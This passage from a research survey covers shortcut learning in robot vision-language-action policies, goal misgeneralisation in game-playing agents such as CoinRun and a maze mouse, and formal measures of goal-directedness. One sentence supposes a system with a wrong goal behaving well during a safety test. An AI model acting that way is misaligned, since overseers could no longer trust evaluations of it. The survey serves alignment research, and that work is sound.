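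Xu and colleagues found that LangForce handled changed requests better than moved objects on LIBERO-PRO. When the request changed, it succeeded in 48% of trials on the Spatial suite, 10% on Object and 11% on Goal, while π0.5 succeeded in at most 1% on any of them. When objects moved, LangForce scored 11%, 10% and 4%, against 20%, 17% and 38% for π0.5. Xu and colleagues suggest that LangForce may rely too much on language and too little on visual input. An instruction shortcut would produce the same pattern, because strengthening the link between words and actions may also strengthen the link between an object's name and its original position.

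Gerigk and colleagues modify the image features instead. Their method, task scrubbing, trains a small classifier to identify the task from these features while adjusting the features to make the classifier fail. This is meant to make the image an unreliable guide to the task during training, so that the policy learns to use the instruction.

In their main test, a robot learned two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle. They then combined each instruction with the other task's angle. A policy that relies on the angle goes for the wrong bowl. These are averages over three training runs, before and after scrubbing:

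| Model | Success, angles swapped | Followed the angle, angles swapped | Success, usual angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |

For π0.5, scrubbing worked in two runs, but in the third the policy still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time. SmolVLA usually failed the task before scrubbing but never followed the angle, so its large improvement must have come from something other than removing this shortcut. With other cues, SmolVLA did follow the scene. It did so in most of Zhang and colleagues' changed-request trials, and in 27.5% of conflicting trials on a real robot whose training had paired each task with a cup colour and a background. Scrubbing reduced that figure to zero and raised success from 47.5% to 92.5%.

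Scrubbing doesn't remove the cue from the network. After training, a probe (a small model trained to read a variable from a network's internal activations) could still identify the task from the image features. Making the policy attend less to the image isn't enough either. When Gerigk and colleagues penalised attention to the image directly, π0 still followed the camera angle in 68% of swapped trials and π0.5 in 79%.

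Gerigk and colleagues have tried the method only on pairs of tasks, and it needs a label for each task. They chose the strength of scrubbing partly by how well one training run did in the swapped tests. Someone who doesn't know which cue will mislead the robot can't choose it this way, and the researchers say choosing the strength from ordinary performance remains an open problem.

Many vision-language-action models generate movements with a separate network, the action expert. It usually starts with random weights, while the vision-language model attached to it is already trained. In *APT*, Xu and colleagues first train the action expert on images and actions without language. They then add new layers that receive the instruction and train the whole policy.

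Starting with an image-only policy is meant to cure the visual shortcut because, once the action expert has learned everything it can from images, only the instruction can reduce its loss further. However, the possible reduction is no larger than in ordinary training, and it is still close to zero if the instruction can almost always be predicted from the image.

Xu and colleagues tested the method by training the same network with and without the first stage. In a simulated pick-and-place task with randomly arranged objects, adding the first stage raised the success rate from 56% to 84% with unfamiliar objects, and from 34% to 58% when the environment was also unfamiliar. On a real robot, the method succeeded in 90 of 110 pick-and-place trials, compared with 63 for π0.5. This second comparison is less informative because the two systems also differ in their design and earlier training.

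### Guidance while the robot runs

Zhang and colleagues turned their two blocked routes into a correction that requires no training. π0.5 generates movements by starting from random noise and changing it in small steps, each of which follows a velocity v that the network predicts. At every step, the correction also computes the velocity with each route blocked. Subtracting these from v gives the influence of the route through the image, v_g, and of the direct route, v_d. For v_g, they block only the link from the object names to the main camera's image. The robot then uses

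v + 5v_g − v_d

which strengthens the first influence and removes the second. They call this pathway-separated guidance. On LIBERO Object with moved objects, the gripper first closed on the right object in 52.6% of trials, up from 22.0%, and the robot completed the task in 40.8%, up from 16.6%. The improvement was smaller but still clear on trials that shared neither a task nor a starting state with those used to choose the weights 5 and 1.

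Separating the routes is important. An earlier method, CAG, compares the model's output with and without the whole instruction and amplifies the difference. With the alphabet soup, this reduced correct reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50, because amplifying the whole instruction also amplified the shortcut. In most of the other attempts, the robot reached for the butter, which now stood where the soup used to be.

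Zhang and colleagues also tested *APT* and several other models on the Spatial, Object and Goal suites of LIBERO-PRO. These are the average success rates, beside those on the four original LIBERO suites:

| Policy | Original LIBERO | Objects moved | Request changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8% | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 7.5% | 24.7% |
| APT | 96.1% | 18.8% | 30.9% |
| π0.5 | 96.7% | 31.7% | 29.6% |
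| π0.5 with pathway-separated guidance | 95.2% | 44.7% | 34.3% |

All five policies score almost equally well on the original tasks, so those scores don't predict the differences on the altered ones. In this comparison, *APT* was about as good as π0.5 with changed requests and worse with moved objects. Xu and colleagues had reported that *APT* was clearly better on both, partly because π0.5 scored between 0% and 1% on changed requests in their results. Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 29.6%. Neither paper explains the discrepancy. Because of it, comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between the two, and it is unclear whether *APT* has an advantage on this benchmark.

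Guidance can only strengthen an ability that the model already has. It never helped π0.5 find the BBQ sauce when the sauce was 22 cm from its usual place and another object was there instead. The words "BBQ sauce" barely drew the model's attention to the right part of the image. On π0, guidance raised the number of correct reaches from 0 to only 6 out of 500. Distance also limits guidance. In one set of tests with objects more than 30 cm from their training positions, π0.5 reached the correct object in none of 246 trials without guidance and in 17 with it.

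## Learned goals and their proxies in game-playing agents

Many game-playing agents receive no goal as input, so researchers cannot change the goal and observe the effect, as they could with the written instructions given to the robots in the previous section. Designers train the agent until it reliably earns a chosen reward, and researchers have to infer its learned goal from its behaviour. If a coin is always at the end of a level, going to the coin and going to the end earn the same reward, so the agent may have learned to do either.

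### Goal misgeneralisation

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the rewarded goal. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random shows a failure of capability instead. The formal definition also requires a measure of whether the agent is acting in a goal-directed way.

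Langosco and colleagues' best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. They trained agents with PPO for 200 million time steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, always with the coin against the wall at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, but generally ignored the coin.

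Varying the coin's position during training largely prevented this. Placing it randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

In a second game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. Agents trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner. Larger regions helped, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

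An agent can learn a proxy that doesn't coincide perfectly with the reward. In a third game, the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so nearly every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes even tried to reach the on-screen icons showing the keys it was carrying.

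### A goal or a reaction

Langosco and colleagues describe the CoinRun agent's proxy goal as "move right". But an agent could behave this way without pursuing any outcome, if it had only learned the habit of running right whenever the way is clear and jumping whenever something is in front of it.

In a paper that mainly promotes their company's own remedy, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a trained *CoinRun* agent with a scripted policy that picks at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The scripted policy got the randomly placed coin in 55.5% of levels, while the trained agent got it in 59.1% of 50,000 levels. They suggest that the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind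 it.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent's goal was to reach the wall. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The agent's actions therefore don't fit the goal of reaching the wall, but they fit a preference for moving right and a simple reaction equally well.

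A detour could separate these explanations. If a wall too high to jump blocked the way and the only route around it began to the left, an agent that pursues the right-hand end should turn back, while one that merely reacts would keep jumping at the wall. Moving the end wall to the left of the starting point could also show whether the agent heads for the wall or just moves right. None of these CoinRun experiments includes either test.

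The maze experiments provide much better evidence of a learned goal than running right in CoinRun. The route from the bottom left to the top right corner winds, so an agent that only ever moved up or right would soon get stuck in a dead end. The trained agent reaches the corner in maze after maze, with different detours each time. Its network has no memory and chooses each move from the current image, so in a sense it only reacts too. But its reactions lead to the same outcome from many different situations, which is what the definition of a learned goal requires.

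It is also unclear how much the coin matters to the CoinRun agent. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let an agent ask an expert for help when it was uncertain which action to take. It asked most often at the right-hand wall and rarely at a misplaced coin. Reaching the coin always ended the level in training, so standing at the wall without a coin was unfamiliar whatever the agent had been pursuing. Its requests for help there therefore do not establish that it had expected a coin.

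Trinh and colleagues then trained a second network to decide when the expert should take over. When this network received the game image, it called the expert in 11.4% of time steps with a coin present and never without one. When it received the agent's internal features instead, it called the expert in 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. They conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. The result supports their conclusion but doesn't prove it, because the second network could have failed to use information about the coin that was in the features. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin may have had a small influence.

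### When the mouse chooses the cheese

"Goes to the corner" is also too simple a description of some maze agents. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In its training mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to the corner and sometimes to the cheese.

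In some mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the mouse's behaviour can't reveal which it prefers. Other mazes have a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. In *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, Grietzer and Turner (2023) ran the mouse through 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right in 71.4% of these mazes.

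To improve on this baseline, they used logistic regression, which models the probability p that the mouse gets the cheese as

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a property of the maze, and a negative coefficient b means that the mouse gets the cheese less often as x increases. They fitted the model to 80% of the mazes and measured its accuracy on the rest, averaging over many random splits. These are the accuracies with one distance at a time:

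| Distance | In a straight line | In steps through the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right 5 × 5 area | 77.5% | 73.5% |
| Cheese to top-right square | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| Decision square to cheese | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| Decision square to top-right square | 71.2% | 70.9% |
| Decision square to top-right 5 × 5 area | 70.8% | 70.8% |

The six distances in the first three rows beat the baseline, and all six had negative coefficients. The mouse was more likely to get cheese that was close to the decision square or the corner.

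### Distances that vary together

The six variables that help predict the mouse's behavior may not all influence it. Cheese that is far from the decision square in a straight line is usually many steps away too, and the two distances had a correlation of 0.886. One distance could therefore predict what the mouse does without influencing it.

Putting both in one regression separates them in principle, because each coefficient then describes mazes that differ in one distance but not the other. Few mazes do, so the estimates are less precise. The variance inflation factor measures this loss of precision:

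VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the proportion of one predictor's variation explained by the others. A correlation of 0.886 gives an R² of about 0.785 and a VIF of about 4.65, so each coefficient's standard error is a little more than twice what it would be if the distances were uncorrelated. A VIF above 4 is a common warning sign of collinearity. The straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner had a VIF of only 1.05 in a regression with these two distances.

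Grietzer and Turner therefore looked for coefficients that kept their sign when other distances joined the regression. These are the coefficients with all six useful distances, and with the three that the researchers kept:

| Distance | Coefficient, all six | Coefficient, three |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −2.522 | −1.405 |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | −1.200 | −0.577 |
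| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.523 | −0.516 |
| Cheese to top-right square, steps | +1.142 | |
| Cheese to top-right area, straight line | +0.282 | |
| Cheese to top-right area, steps | −0.003 | |

The regression was right in 84.1% of mazes when it used all six distances and in 82.4% when it used three. The coefficients for the other three distances either changed sign or fell almost to zero. Grietzer and Turner advise against interpreting them, partly because adding almost any fourth distance improved accuracy by a similar amount, and these gains were not additive.

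A change of sign doesn't prove that an influence is absent, though. In the drug trial described earlier, the drug looked harmful until the analysis took account of gender, and the reversed result was the correct one. Something similar could be happening here. The algorithm that generates these mazes leaves only one route between any two squares, so the walk from the cheese to the corner always passes through the decision square:

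steps from cheese to corner = steps from cheese to decision square + steps from decision square to corner

If the distance from the decision square to the cheese is fixed, a longer walk from the cheese to the corner means the corner is further from the decision square. The positive coefficient could then mean that the mouse chooses the cheese more readily when the corner is far away, which would be sensible. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues had found a similar positive coefficient in an earlier regression, for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the corner, which puzzled them. The later analysis treats it as an artefact.

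### What the edited mazes added

Grietzer and Turner also dropped each of their three distances in turn. Without the distance from the cheese to the corner, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 75.9%. Without either one of the two distances to the cheese, it fell only to 81.9% or 81.7%, because either can largely replace the other. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping the straight-line distance to the cheese did not reduce accuracy. The coefficient for that distance had kept the same sign in every test, but the regressions were not enough to establish whether the distance had any independent influence.

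If the mouse values the cheese and the corner, and prefers to get rewards sooner, its choices should depend on how many steps away they are. It would have no reason to consider the straight-line distance to cheese on the other side of a wall.

Editing mazes by hand avoids the correlation. The researchers could move walls to lengthen the path from the decision square to the cheese without changing any straight-line distance. This reliably made the mouse less likely to turn toward the cheese. They measured the probability of the first move at the decision square instead of how often the mouse got the cheese, because its moves are partly random and a longer path gives it more chances to take a wrong turn.

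The researchers also edited mazes to change the distance between the cheese and the corner, and the results agreed with the regression. In one pair of mazes, the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner but wouldn't make a two-square detour for cheese further from it. Edits that change only the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese are harder to make, and they gave mixed results.

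Grietzer and Turner are confident that the number of steps to the cheese and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner matter, but only weakly believe that the straight-line distance to the cheese does too. They describe their edits as extensive but not rigorous, and don't report how many they made or the average effect. The edits are still the better evidence about the number of steps, since they change it directly. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues had already found channels in the network that track the cheese's location.

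The researchers suggest that the mouse has several context-dependent tendencies instead of one fixed goal. They acknowledge that a simple goal might still explain the data, for instance if the mouse gained value at every step for being near the corner, plus a fixed bonus for reaching the cheese.

### Choosing between features of an object

An agent can't use position as a proxy for the rewarded object if the object appears in random places, but it can still respond to only some of the object's features. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it generalised by colour instead of shape.

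Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find objects with particular colours and shapes, 12 of them on one object and 96 on one object followed by another. They then tested every agent with all 276 pairs of 24 objects, in 100 mazes per pair. To check whether an agent's choices were consistent, they gave each object a score and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

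P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score(B) − score(A)))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Training had not rewarded consistent choices between objects. Because the objects moved from maze to maze, this result is also good evidence that the agents were pursuing objects rather than places.

Here shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the gem. Brown and Young attribute the result to the type of image-processing network they used, but the earlier agent used the same general type. The particular colours and shapes probably also affect which feature an agent follows.

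An agent's preferences also depend on what it learned first. Agents kept some preference for features of their first object after training on the second. If both objects were red, for example, the preference for red grew stronger and the agent learned less about the second object's shape. An agent that can already reach the reward by following one feature gains little from learning another. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so the results for individual agents are less reliable than the overall patterns.

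### Finding distinguishing levels during training

A varied training set may not contain enough exceptions to correct an agent, even though randomly placing the coin in 2% of levels can be enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level distinguishing if a policy can pursue the proxy perfectly and still fall well short on the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is not distinguishing, but most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are.

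Suppose a share α of the training levels are distinguishing and the total reward in each level is between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in these, so its average return V satisfies

V(proxy policy) ≥ V(best policy) − α

In practice, training stops a little short of the best policy. If it can stop at any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at the proxy policy. The same problem arises for a worker whose manager follows its habit 99% of the time.

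Their remedy changes which levels the agent trains on. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the return it misses compared with the best possible policy:

regret(π, θ) = max_π′ V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Minimax regret training aims to find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. A second algorithm, the adversary, selects levels where the current policy has high regret. If the mouse heads for the corner and ignores the cheese, the adversary selects levels with the cheese away from the corner, without being given the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax solution is also within ε of the best return on any mix of the available levels. The proof assumes a perfect adversary, a policy that can observe the whole level, and a reward that stays correct in unusual levels.

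The experiments tested two practical adversaries. PLR⊥ samples levels from the ordinary training set and keeps for further training those where the agent's estimated regret is highest. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the levels it has kept, such as moving a wall or the mouse's starting point, to create similar ones. In the main experiments, these edits could produce more distinguishing levels from existing ones but could never turn an ordinary level into one.

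The three tasks involved cheese that is usually in the corner, cheese that is usually on a dish, and a version of the keys and chests game. With ordinary training, the agents learned the proxy unless about 10% of levels distinguished it from the goal in the corner and keys tasks, or about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, 1% was enough for every regret-based method. When ACCEL could calculate the best possible return exactly, it did well in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%.

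A low score in a distinguishing level could also mean that the agent is incompetent there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked for this in two ways. The agents that failed did well in ordinary levels, so they could navigate. When they missed the cheese in distinguishing levels, they reliably reached the corner or the dish, although no training run had rewarded that. In the keys task, the researchers used the average number of keys the agent carried as a rough measure of proxy pursuit, which is less direct because even a good policy collects some keys.

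### Where minimax regret training falls short

Outside an experiment, researchers usually don't know the best possible return in a level, so they estimate regret by comparing the agent's current return with the highest return it has ever achieved there. This failed badly in the keys task. An agent that wastes time on keys seldom gets a high return in a level with few chests, so its best past return is also low, and its estimated regret is therefore low. The adversary then skips the levels the agent most needs to train on, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

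Choosing levels where the agent scores lowest doesn't solve this. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in the corner task, walls cut off the cheese in about 80% of the levels the adversary collected for most training mixes. Regret is a better criterion because it is zero in these levels, where no policy could do better.

Success on average can also hide failures. The researchers kept one maze's walls and starting point fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions. Some agents trained with regret-based methods still did poorly at certain positions. The dish results also depend on how the input was encoded. The researchers made the dish conspicuous by encoding its position six times and the cheese's only once. When they encoded both once, even ordinary training was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels.

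PLR⊥ cannot find distinguishing levels if the training set contains none. Even then, ACCEL succeeded if its edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, but a designer must allow the right kind of edit. The guarantee also covers only the levels that training can produce. If the cheese were yellow in all of them, no selection of levels could teach the agent to pursue cheese rather than yellow things.

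## Whether predicting behaviour justifies attributing a goal

When a trained mouse reaches the corner of maze after maze, it's natural to conclude that it is pursuing the corner. The reasoning usually goes like this:

- The agent's behaviour fits goal G.
- G predicts the behaviour better than chance.
- Therefore, the agent acts because of G.

Both premises are true of the worker that turns left at red doors. Its behaviour matches its goal in 86% of trials, so an observer who knows the goal can predict its direction 86% of the time instead of 50%. Yet the goal has no effect on its behaviour. The argument also has an unstated premise, that nothing else the agent responds to would explain the behaviour equally well. This premise is false here because door colour, the confound, predicts 95% of the worker's turns and so explains its behaviour better than the goal does.

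A goal can therefore easily predict behaviour better than chance just by correlating with whatever actually drives the behaviour. To make the inference from prediction to goal valid, one can add the missing premise or weaken the conclusion.

### Three accounts of goal attribution

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that we are justified in treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well. He calls this taking the intentional stance. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss some of his examples in *Agents and Devices*. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, while Newtonian physics predicts the whole path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it keeps the room near the set temperature" and "it starts heating below the set temperature" are equally simple. The network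 that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is a short and useful description of it.

On this account, "the agent pursues G" means roughly that assuming the agent has goal G predicts its behaviour well. The red-door worker therefore counts as pursuing G as long as its manager keeps behaving the same way.

A counterfactual account attributes goals based on what the agent would do if things were different. Researchers can test a commanded goal by changing the goal itself, and the goal effect measures the result. A learned goal has no input to overwrite, so they have to change the consequences of the agent's actions instead. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) discusses a version by Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent as a system that adapts when the workings of its environment change. A robot can pass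 one test and fail the other. For example, the model π0 usually changed direction when researchers asked for a different object, but it went to where that object used to be.

According to a third account, the agent pursues G if an internal state represents G and produces the behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to want such an account. A system with the wrong goal might behave well when doing so served that goal, for example during a safety test, and its good behaviour would then be poor evidence of its goal.

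But internal states can be hard to interpret. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that two systems can implement the same goal in entirely different ways. A goal may also depend on facts outside the agent. A mouse that represents only "something yellow" might still count as looking for cheese if the yellow things in its world are cheese.

The accounts can give different answers for the same agent. In the Frozen T-Maze, the description "it is going to the exit that matches the signal" predicts the trained agent's behaviour almost perfectly until someone adds ice. Changing the signal at the start changes where the agent goes, but changing it later doesn't. By then the agent's location guides where it goes, a role that belongs to an internal state in the third account.

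### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure how useful a goal is for predicting an agent's behaviour. They start with a utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome, and work out how an agent pursuing U would behave. Because real agents make mistakes, the researchers consider every average utility that an agent could achieve. For each one, they take the policy that achieves it while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. By using these maximum entropy policies, they assume nothing about the agent beyond how well it does on U.

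The score of a policy π is the accuracy of whichever maximum entropy policy π′ predicts it best, minus the accuracy of guessing at random. For a single decision among n actions, this is

MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π[log π′(a | s) − log(1/n)]

where E_π is the average over what the agent really does and the logarithms are natural. With several decisions, the terms add up. A score of zero means that U predicts no better than chance, and the maximum is log n per decision.

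In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right, each equally often. It sees the cheese and moves one way or the other. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. Each maximum entropy policy goes toward the cheese with some fixed probability q. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction uses q = 0.8, and the score is

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

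A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable with q = 1, so it scores 0 + 0.69 = 0.69, the maximum for two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because q can be zero. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent avoidance is no more likely to be an accident than consistent pursuit. They note, however, that one could give such policies a negative score.

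### A mouse that always turns left

Now consider a mouse that turns left every time and ignores the cheese. If the cheese is on the left in a share p of trials, the mouse gets it in a share p of trials. The best prediction then uses q = p, which gives

MEG = log 2 + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Here are its scores beside those of a mouse that always goes to the cheese:

| Cheese on the left | Always turns left | Always goes to the cheese |
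|---|---|---|
| 100% of trials | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% of trials | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 50% of trials | 0 | 0.69 |

The left-turning mouse has the same policy in all three rows, so its score changes only because the environment does. When the cheese is always on the left, this mouse looks exactly as goal-directed as one that follows the cheese. When the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, it gets the same score as a mouse that goes to the cheese nine times out of ten wherever the cheese is.

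The same thing happens with goal-conditioned workers. If obeying is worth +1 and disobeying −1, the worker that ignores its goal and the worker that obeys 86% of the time at any door both score 0.29 when the manager picks goals as usual. If an engineer instead picks the goals by tossing a coin, the first worker's score falls to zero and the second's stays at 0.29.

One defence of the measure is that its purpose is prediction. If the cheese is always on the left, "it wants the cheese" perfectly predicts that the mouse will turn left, and an observer who sees only such trials will make no wrong predictions by believing it. MacDermott and colleagues say that their score covers only the distribution of situations in which they compute it. They also warn that a spurious goal may predict well there because it correlates with a true one. They suggest computing the score in environments altered by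 intervention, but leave this to future work.

The table shows why that would help and why the choice of intervention matters. Replacing the cheese with a larger piece on the same side would leave the left-turning mouse at 0.69. The experimenter has to consider "left" as an alternative to "cheese" before knowing to move the cheese to the right.

The mouse also scores 0.69 in every row for the goal of being on the left. When nobody knows which utility function to test, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of them and report the highest score. But if that class includes preferences over the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the class contains a preference for exactly the actions that policy takes. They therefore recommend measuring goals in terms of outcomes. This doesn't help with a mouse that makes a single move, since turning left and ending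 up on the left are the same event. Distinguishing a habit from a goal requires a longer task with obstacles along the way.

### Testing the objections to the measure

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their objections are about this particular measure, so one can check them against its definition.

Rajcic and Søgaard first remove the cheese from the mouse's grid. No strategy is then better than random wandering at getting cheese, and they conclude that every agent counts as directed toward whatever it can't influence. The formal definition gives the opposite result. If all policies achieve the same utility, the only maximum entropy policy is the random one, which predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than chance, so the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this in a footnote but reply that zero is also the highest score available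 in that grid. That is true, but a mouse that wants the absent cheese and one that doesn't would both score zero, so the grid provides no evidence either way. MacDermott and colleagues interpret it the same way.

Their stone that craves cheese but can't move scores zero for the same reason, and so does a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. The mouse's score follows directly from the definition, because both moves lead to the same utility. This holds even if, as Rajcic and Søgaard suspect might be the case, the black hole falls outside the proof, which covers utilities that the agent can't affect.

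The objection about granularity is much stronger. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. If two of these goals assign the same utilities to the mouse's options in every situation considered, the definition must give them the same score. Only a new situation, such as a choice between cheese and bread, can distinguish them.

However, the measure can detect when behaviour favours a narrower goal. MacDermott and colleagues computed scores in CliffWorld, a grid where an agent must reach a goal region without the wind blowing it off a cliff. With a region of one square, the best policy scored 37.8 for the intended goal. With four squares it scored only 18.9, because more policies reach a larger target, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the policy was trying to. But a search over other utility functions found one with a score of 35.4. The policy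 always headed for the nearest squares of the region, so "reach those squares" described its behaviour better than the intended goal did.

Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid, each observing and reacting to the other. The causal graph then contains a loop, which the definition doesn't allow, and game-theoretic methods for handling such loops quickly require too much computation as the number of options grows. This is a limit while both mice are adapting, but if one has a fixed policy, an analyst can treat it as part of the other's environment and compute the score as usual. For example, a manager and worker influence each other throughout training, but the worker's score under that manager is well defined once training ends.

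Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and the model someone has chosen for it, not a property of the system. MacDermott and colleagues largely agree, since they stress that the result depends on the choice of variables. But whether the left-turning mouse turns right when the cheese is on the right is a fact about the mouse, and it doesn't depend on the observer. People may disagree about whether to call that fact "having a goal", but they would all expect the same thing to happen when someone moves the cheese.

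### Comparing a goal with a simpler explanation

Orseau and colleagues compare a goal with a rival explanation instead of with chance. Their method asks whether a moving triangle in a grid is better described as an agent or as a device. An agent mostly takes a shortest path to one of four coloured balloons. A device picks each move based only on what is in front of it and which way it last moved. If the two descriptions are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

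P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

The triangle's moves were about 940 times as probable for an agent as for a device when it went straight to the magenta balloon, but hundreds of millions of times as probable for a device as for an agent when it ran in circles. In another test, it followed the walls and again counted as a device, although an observer might be inclined to say it wanted to avoid walls. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because a device would hardly ever have reached it.

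A simple version of their formulas applies to the left-turning mouse. Suppose a device turns left with some unknown probability and an agent goes to the cheese with some unknown probability, with all values equally likely beforehand. If the cheese is on the left in all ten trials, each description gives the mouse's behaviour a probability of 1/11, and the chance that the mouse is an agent stays at 50%. More trials with the cheese on the left would not change that. If the cheese is on the right in one of the ten trials and the mouse still turns left, the probability under the agent description falls to 1/110, and the chance that the mouse is a device rises to 91%.

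This is better than the result from maximum entropy goal-directedness, which gave the mouse the maximum score when the cheese was always on the left. But the method can reject a goal only in favour of an alternative that somebody has included. It can also establish that a system is an agent without identifying its goal. In one trajectory, the triangle entered a corridor that led to several balloons, and for a while the method couldn't determine which balloon was the target.

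Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, instead ask where a policy is likely to have come from. One procedure picks a policy at random. Another picks a reward function at random and then takes a policy that is optimal for it. The goal-directedness of a policy π₀ is the ratio

G(π₀) = P(π₀ | random reward) / P(π₀ | random policy)

Another version favours policies that are optimal for sparse rewards, which are zero almost everywhere. This is meant to exclude contrived reward functions that can rationalise almost any behaviour. The probabilities are hard to compute, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict which procedure produced a policy. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of policies from each procedure and assigns an 80% probability that a policy came from a reward, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

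In tests on random environments with ten states and four actions, the feature that best identified the optimised policies was how often they chose an action that leaves the agent where it is. Optimised policies did this less often than random ones. However, a policy might keep moving for many reasons, so the classifier could itself be relying on a proxy feature, and give a high rating to a policy that moves around pointlessly.

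A second experiment used versions of the language model Llama 2 trained on either every word fragment in a text or just one, as an analogue of dense and sparse rewards. A classifier could tell the versions apart from their internal activations, even on models trained with a different dataset, so the type of training leaves a detectable trace. The researchers assumed that the sparsely trained versions were more goal-directed and did not test this.

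### Allowing for what the agent can do

So far, the danger has been attributing a goal too readily. An agent may also pursue a goal and fail because the task is too hard, which makes ability a confounder of a different kind. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing an agent with what it could have achieved:

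goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (achievable return − random return)

Suppose a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average. Given its skill at measuring, the model could reach 17 cm, but it reaches 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or one half.

Everitt and colleagues test the necessary skills separately to estimate what a model could achieve. In the tower task, the model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement is noisy. In a separate test, it only has to estimate one block's height. They then simulate an agent that makes errors of the same size as the model's and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

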